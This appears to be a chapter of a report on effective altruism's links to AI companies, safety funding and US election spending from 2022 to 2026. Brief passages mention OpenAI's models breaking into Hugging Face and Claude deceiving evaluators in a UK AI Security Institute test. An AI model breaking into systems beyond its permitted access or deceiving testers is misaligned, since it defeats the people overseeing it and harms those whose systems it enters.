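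When asked to rank threats to the United States, 72% of respondents put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for people gradually handing over control to AI. They agree most with effective altruists on practical limits. Nearly all (96%) said that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and 67% wanted to ban cyber operations that AI carries out on its own. An officer can support both rules because of what an enemy or a faulty system might do next year, without holding any view on humanity's long-term future.

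## 2022 to 2026: AI companies, their founders and their money

Between 2022 and 2026, one of effective altruism's two biggest donors was convicted of fraud, and critics blamed the movement's ideas for the brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive. Meanwhile Anthropic, whose founders had close ties to the movement, became one of the world's most valuable companies. Its founders and staff have promised to give away so much stock that they could soon outspend every existing funder of AI safety. That prospect has strengthened the objections that safety rules mainly protect the leading AI companies and that effective altruists are too close to those companies to restrain them.

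### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Torres (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that MacAskill had lunch in 2012 with Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, and became his moral adviser. Bankman-Fried took up "earning to give", choosing a well-paid job in order to donate more. He founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019.

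In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, with Nick Beckstead in charge and MacAskill as an adviser. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to causes such as AI safety and pandemic prevention. By September it had committed about $160 million.

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay because Alameda had spent much of the money. Customers were missing about $8 billion. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

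The movement lost the Future Fund's unpaid grants, the larger sums it had expected in later years, and some money it had already received. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors. AI safety groups became even more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The damage to the movement's reputation has lasted longer. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. Jacobin describes an uproar in 2026 when Manifund, a fundraising platform for the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty to fraud. *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026) accuses technology founders of using the movement's language to excuse reckless ways of making money.

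It is harder to tell whether the ideas contributed to the fraud. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Bankman-Fried an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything survives all ten is about one in 840. Ellison later testified that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his utilitarian ethics.

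This is good evidence that he took expected-value reasoning to an extreme, but not that the movement taught him to steal. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, warns against doing harm for the sake of a better outcome. Plenty of financiers with no such philosophy have misused customers' money. The stronger criticism is that leading effective altruists knew about his attitude to risk and still let so much depend on him.

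### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

Two of the four had clear ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, and Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist. Neither was known as an effective altruist. Toner and McCauley needed the votes of both D'Angelo and Sutskever for a majority.

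Later accounts mostly concern Altman's honesty:

- **Emmett Shear**, the interim chief executive, wrote days after the removal that it was not over "any specific disagreement on safety".
- **WilmerHale**, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired, concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down. It found that worries about product safety or the pace of development were not the cause, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.
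- **Toner** said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.
- **Sutskever** testified in October 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

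These witnesses had reasons to protect themselves, and OpenAI's new board chose the law firm. But Sutskever's memo is hard to explain as an effective altruist plot, because he was a scientist outside the movement and got much of his material from another executive, Mira Murati.

Effective altruism may have mattered more to what happened next. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the company might collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. He also recalled that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic that weekend, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. A director who sees AI as a threat to humanity may be more willing than most to let a company fail. But OpenAI's charter put humanity ahead of investors, so a director could have reached that view from the charter alone.

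The episode hurt the movement's strategy as well as its image. Open Philanthropy had made its 2017 grant to OpenAI partly to get a board seat, which Karnofsky held before Toner joined. When the board used its greatest power and fired the chief executive, OpenAI's staff and its largest investor, Microsoft, helped to reverse the decision within a week. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

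### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Many of their early connections ran through effective altruism:

- **Investors.** Jaan Tallinn led the first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz also took part, as did the foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures. FTX invested $500 million in 2022.
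- **Family and friends.** Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky in 2017, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Chris Olah, were already his friends.
- **Early commitments.** Dario Amodei and Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, were among the first hundred people to take the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell was once married to MacAskill.
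- **Staff and oversight.** Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from the grantmaker to work on Claude's character. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, has served on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Pollard (2026) writes in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan bonded as doctoral students over which charitable causes could do the most good.

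The Amodeis and Askell deny that effective altruism defines them or Anthropic. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she doesn't "identify with that terminology" and called it a bit outdated. Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company, but said "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Several facts support them. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and its biggest private investors reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of its money comes from customers, many of whom use its models to write software. Its charitable giving doesn't follow the movement's method either. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports a $50 million commitment to charities in the San Francisco area, whose first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will also donate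 to a savings scheme for American children. Neither choice would compare well with malaria nets on the good done per dollar.

Critics sometimes define membership in effective altruism so loosely that nobody could disprove it. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) describes the company's newly rich employees as effective altruists, people hiding the fact, or people curious about the movement, so an employee's denial counts as evidence of hiding.

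But people who deny being effective altruists may have changed their label more than their views. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. The ties show that Anthropic's founders found friends, early money and some of their ideas in effective altruism. Nobody has published how many employees consider themselves effective altruists today.

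### What Anthropic's shares could pay for

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) reports that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the first day's closing price at about $1.75 trillion. By 23 November the shares had fallen to $87.64.

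FTX missed most of this gain because its bankruptcy managers sold its stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay customers. The stake would probably have been worth tens of billions at the listing.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million shares. At the offer price, each would give away $16 billion and keep $4 billion. The pledges are much less certain than the other two sources of charitable money from Anthropic.

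| Source | Value at $87.64 a share | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company controls the fund and has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | About $70 billion | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | About $118 billion | Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable"; the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

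None of this money has to go to AI safety, but 1% of the total, which is about $262 billion, would be $2.6 billion. For comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, had already listed in June.

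AI safety funders are growing quickly even before most of this money arrives. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough estimates for the largest.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Its main donors invested early in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises many different donors |
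| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Invested early in Anthropic |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Tallinn, its main donor, invested early in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, its co-founder, invested early in Anthropic |

Funders with a direct link to OpenAI or Anthropic account for about 80% of the money expected in 2026, so a researcher who wants to avoid all of them has few places to apply. Not all of this money comes from AI shares, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook.

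Coefficient Giving now makes much larger grants than it did a decade ago. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, the alignment organisation, is more than five times what it gave OpenAI in 2017. It also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

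To reduce its own conflict of interest, Coefficient Giving promised in October 2026 to donate any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The aim is to keep its work on AI policy "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If those companies' share prices rose, the gains would pay for nets rather than add to Coefficient Giving's budget.

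The promise doesn't cover shares that other donors own. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They have not named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check who benefits from the stake.

### The calls to slow down

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026).

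Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI, disputes the popular story that Coxon became alarmed on the job. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel argues that Coxon had feared AI for years and timed his exit with help from effective altruists, though he accepts that the fear seems sincere. If Goertzel is right about the history, the resignation shows little about whether working at AI companies changes people's minds, but Coxon's warning could still be true.

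On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for AI companies worldwide to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, as Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Amodei wanted safety research to have time to catch up, independent auditors to check the companies, and countries to cooperate on rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts. The essay and the posts all appeared within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

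The four men agreed on a direction but did not commit to a speed limit or a date. OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, around the same time. Ten weeks after his essay, Amodei took Anthropic public, raising money that will help it keep building AI.

Just before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published the "MisAnthropic Statement", which criticises Anthropic for the risks it takes. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Anthropic had itself spent more than 90 pages of its share filing warning of risks from its technology, including existential ones. Those pages are weak evidence of sincerity, since companies list risks there partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Amodei's essay is somewhat better evidence, because telling investors that growth should slow could have cost him money.

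### The case for going faster

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, is the best-known opponent of a slowdown. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that intelligence has improved almost everything people value, and that AI will give everyone more of it. He thinks AI will not want to kill people, because it is mathematics and code without the drives that evolution gave animals. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, calls it "a form of murder" when people die because AI that could have saved them was delayed.

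Others call themselves effective accelerationists, a name that mocks effective altruism. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who first wrote under a pseudonym, helped start the group in 2022. He believes that civilisation grows by capturing more energy and intelligence, and that central control over AI is more dangerous than AI itself.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes a more commercial argument. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. He accused Amodei of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that developing it in the open is safer. Amodei called the accusation an "outrageous lie". Huang has also said that predictions of doom discourage investment that would make AI safer. He has a financial interest in opposing a slowdown, which could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. But Nvidia also owns shares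 in Anthropic, so it benefits when Anthropic does well.

Andreessen is right that delay has a downside. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean that 6 million people, or 0.075% of everyone alive, died who could have been saved. The delay would save more living people than it left to die only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10% could easily believe that a well-used year would do this, but someone who puts it below 0.01%, as LeCun does, could not.

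Andreessen's claim that machines have no drives, which is much like LeCun's, is less persuasive. Claude's deception in the UK AI Security Institute's test is evidence against both claims.

### Whether safety rules protect the leaders

Andreessen also revives an old theory about regulation, named after the Baptists and bootleggers of the Prohibition era. Baptists supported bans on alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because the bans let them sell illegal alcohol at a higher price. On this view, effective altruists are the Baptists and AI companies are the bootleggers. When an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, economists call it regulatory capture.

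Fixed compliance costs are a greater burden for smaller companies. If audits, security and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, the bill would be about 0.06% of the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone. It would be 2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and twice the revenue of a start-up with $5 million.

The laws that have passed largely avoid this problem, because California and New York apply their most extensive requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The leading companies also haven't behaved as if strict rules would help them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic accepted it only after Wiener weakened it.

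Other policies deserve more suspicion. A licensing agency could refuse a newcomer a license, perhaps on the advice of experts who used to work for the newcomer's competitors. A slowdown could also keep the leading companies ahead if it stopped everyone, although their competitors would catch up if it applied only to the most advanced models.

Companies can also benefit from weak rules that replace stronger ones. In October 2026 a draft federal AI bill written by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Mowshowitz wants much stricter AI safety rules, so he has no reason to exaggerate this danger on the industry's behalf.

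Newton accepts that people can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture, but thinks the companies' warnings still deserve attention. A company's motive is a good reason to read its proposals closely, but not to dismiss the risk, which scientists with no shares in these companies also describe.

### Whether the movement is too close to restrain them

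Williams thinks the movement's ties to AI companies prevent it from stopping them, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. Williams also complains that effective altruists would let AI inherit the future, a charge with some basis in longtermist philosophy. Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate of the future population includes conscious digital minds, and someone who values such minds as much as people might accept a world in which digital minds replace humans. But longtermists usually treat a loss of control as a catastrophe, as did the AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026.

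In Jacobin, Jacob Davis makes the financial version of the argument. He thinks AI safety grants mostly support a privileged circle of researchers, conferences and fellowships, and that much of their research makes AI more capable. His second claim has some merit. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped develop training from human feedback as safety research, and it later made chatbots far more useful to paying customers.

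Davis's complaint about the circle is weaker, because any funder of a specialised field pays specialists, just as cancer charities mostly pay cancer researchers. The danger is that the same small group may also judge whether the work succeeds.

Some groups that got early funding from the movement do oppose the companies. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement against Anthropic, and its political arm sponsored SB 1047. This is only partly reassuring, because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the center in 2023, and an organisation that still relies on these donors, or hopes for gifts from Anthropic's employees, has more to lose.

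The listing has made this conflict much larger. A strict law that halved Anthropic's share price would also cut about $130 billion from the gifts that the company, its founders and its staff have promised. Charities that expect a share of that money now have a financial reason to hope that AI companies keep growing, even if nobody at Anthropic asks them for anything. Coefficient Giving's promise to give shares away solves part of the problem. Donors could solve more of it by selling their AI shares early and committing the money for several years. A charity could then campaign for a law that Anthropic opposes without risking its budget.

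## 2022 to 2026: campaign groups, voters and election spending

Before 2023, few people outside research institutes and donors' offices campaigned about catastrophic risk from AI. By the midterm elections of November 2026, teachers' unions, child-safety groups and clergy were campaigning too, often for their own reasons. Super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules outspent those that wanted lighter ones. These US political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Most Americans say AI worries them, but hardly any say it decides their vote.

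### Two public letters

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It warned about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation, so people with different worries could sign. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

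No leading company paused. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might not have affected it much anyway. The letter had more effect on politicians. Twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act said in April that they shared some of its concerns, and called for an international summit. Britain held one in November, though Sunak had his own reasons for wanting it.

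The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, went much further, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. The statement doesn't say who would decide when those conditions had been met. More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

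No government has adopted the ban, but at least one successful candidate has called for one. Abdul El-Sayed, who won as the Democratic nominee for senator in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October 2026 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). That summer's hacking incidents probably did more than the statement to make his position respectable, but the statement had already shown that well-known people on the left and the right would publicly support a ban.

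### Allies with their own reasons

Some campaign groups take money from donors with ties to effective altruism, some have hired people from its organisations, and others have no such connection. Wang (2026) traces several of these links in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang names Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter of Encode AI, and reports that Page Hedley, a leader of the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025.

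*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI, reports that two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, back a super PAC called Guardrails Alliance. Employees of AI companies also fund it.

| Group | Relation to effective altruism | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Encode AI | Takes money from a funder close to the movement | Safety laws; it began as a student campaign against biased algorithms |
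| Guidelight AI Standards | Has a leader who worked for a funder close to the movement | Common safety standards and a slower pace for automated AI research |
| American Federation of Teachers | Independent | A say for workers in how schools and employers use AI |
| Common Sense Media | Independent; it has rated films and games for parents since 2003 | Limits on what chatbots may do with children |
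| Catholic Church | Independent | Human control of weapons and respect for human dignity |

Safety groups bring technical experts and donors to the alliance. Unions bring members who vote, and a bereaved parent can hold a senator's attention better than a probability estimate can. The two sides can also agree on particular measures. Common Sense Media fought the proposed ten-year restriction on state AI laws because it would have blocked rules for children's chatbots, while safety groups fought it because it would have blocked rules for frontier models. In a passage about weapons in its January 2025 note on AI, the Vatican said that warnings of existential risk demand serious attention.

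Many effective altruists would consider a perfectly safe AI system that did most people's jobs a success, but their union allies would not. According to Gage, supporters of Guardrails Alliance think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself, and they want to make AI-industry money a political liability. Their more immediate difficulty is that some of their own money comes from people who work in the industry. The teachers' federation has also accepted funding from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in using AI.

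### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harm

Some organisations that want strict rules for AI have kept their distance from this alliance. One is AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin and Zurich that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its objections to effective altruism and longtermism. They accept that AI brings long-term risks and that future people matter, but they criticise expected-value calculations, which let future generations outweigh any present harm and leave out rights and dignity because nobody can quantify them.

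They also think the calculation leaves out slower routes to disaster. Human rights abuses might weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a serious threat. They argue that longtermists prefer dangers with short causal chains because these are easier to model, but concede that showing such a bias would take further research. The work on AI-enabled human takeover that Longview and MacAskill now promote partly answers this criticism, since it concerns courts, officials and elections.

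Loi and his colleagues add that worrying about superintelligence suits AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument applies better to talk about distant dangers than to bills such as SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, was published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how concerned they were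 about various dangers.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them much more throughout. Worrying more about one risk does not seem to make people worry less about others, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts.

But money and officials' time are limited. A grant for alignment research can't also pay for an investigation of a biased welfare system, and the trade unionists and campaigners who complained about the guest list at Bletchley were objecting to a shortage of seats. Hoes and Gilardi did not test that kind of competition, but lawmaking offers a little evidence on it. In autumn 2025, California passed both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, which requires safeguards for companion chatbots, so one subject did not crowd out the other there.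 The objection is more convincing for philanthropy, because a few donors decide where most AI safety money goes.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Public concern that AI could cause human extinction is widespread, but the share of people who express it depends heavily on the question. In April 2023, 46% of Americans polled by YouGov were very or somewhat concerned that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth". That same year, Rethink Priorities, which also surveys effective altruists, asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war.

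Both results can be true, since a person may worry about AI and still expect a nuclear war to come first. In 2026, 63% of respondents told Politico that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This figure is hard to compare with either result because the question was different, and one person might call a 2% chance moderate while another means 30%. It is good evidence that most people don't dismiss the idea, but it doesn't show much about how likely they think it is.

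General unease about AI is even more common. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% had fears and concerns about AI's growth. Support for slowing down also predates the alarm of 2026. In 2023, YouGov described the pause letter to people and asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development"; 69% were in favour. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which probably raised the figure.

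It is much less clear whether these worries change votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll that asked people to name the most important issue for their vote in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. But in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Gage. The first question allowed one answer, while the second asked about AI directly and let people call several things major. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) acknowledges that even in the NBC poll, more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from claiming that AI decided the election, but they say its effect is unclear.

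### From Carrick Flynn to Alex Bores

The first attempt to use the movement's money to elect an effective altruist to Congress failed badly. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSET, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, campaigning mainly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on the campaign. Flynn got about 13,000 votes and lost to the state legislator Andrea Salinas, 37% to 18%. The spending became an issue in the race because voters wanted to know why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about their district.

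The AI industry then launched its own super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The group supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future's model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish the crypto industry's opponents and reward its friends in both parties.

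A rival network, Public First, started months later to support stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. Gage puts Anthropic's total at $40 million. But Wang reports that the same non-profit provides most of the money for Jobs and Democracy, Public First's super PAC for Democrats. Sledge's and Wang's accounts are compatible if the condition covers only some of Anthropic's gifts. Even if it covers all of them, the gifts could still help fund campaigns, because the non-profit could spend Anthropic's money on its other work and save its other donors' money for elections.

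The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The race became the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores finished second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

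The super PAC then began to lose support from its donors. Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI's staff, that a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving, and that the super PAC received no donations in the third quarter. Although it opposes regulation, it spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. By Sledge's count, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election by late October.

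### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage uses a different tracker and gets $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Totals for single races also differ. Sataua counts $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million. The table uses the higher figure.

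| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
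| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
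| California 11th | Public First: at least $3 million to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |

Democrats won every race in the table except Nebraska's, regardless of which candidate the AI groups backed. In the Florida race, the only one where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so party explains these results better than AI spending does.

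The same is true of the election's most impressive record. Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The reported total of 11 counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because he is on both groups' lists. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party. Gage, who reports the record, also warns that the effect of the groups' spending is hard to separate from that of the wave against Republicans.

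Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what people want, because the ballot questions had no party labels. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, and Graham's opponent made good use of the nickname "Data Center Darline". But a vote against a data centre may be about electricity bills, water or noise. Safety groups gained allies from this anger, but they may not have persuaded anyone of the risk of extinction.

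Leading the Future copied Fairshake in order to frighten politicians, but it failed to do so. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank and says it is preparing for 2028. Public First's record is also mixed. The Democrats it backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, which is a problem for a network that wants both parties to support AI safety.

### Whether anyone planned the alarm of 2026

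Some critics believe effective altruists organised that year's wave of public warnings. Wang describes "a premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown, in an account that begins with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Guidelight and Encode helped organise the letter.

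Wang's evidence is mostly about people's careers, grants and donations. Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. Anthropic ranks first among Obernolte's campaign contributors and second among Lieu's. These rankings count gifts from employees and political committees, because American companies can't donate directly to federal candidates. The case against Hedley's colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Wang links him to effective altruism through the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for promoting technological progress and economic growth.

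These ties help to explain how the organisers knew one another, but they can't show that anyone planned the whole sequence, which began when OpenAI admitted its own accident. Campaigners of every kind keep bills and letters ready for an event that makes people listen. The employees' letter named the two organisations behind it, so that part of the coordination was public.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Goertzel argues that effective altruists helped with the timing. He points out that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college of political technology that had reportedly received grants from two effective altruist funds. According to a research group that read its filings, the foundation Good Ventures also gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, though Goertzel admits that the figure is now hard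 to check. 80,000 Hours had for years advised people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from inside.

Coxon denied that his resignation was a marketing stunt. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares. The shares were probably worth many times the scholarship, though Coxon had already worked at OpenAI and may not have needed the money.

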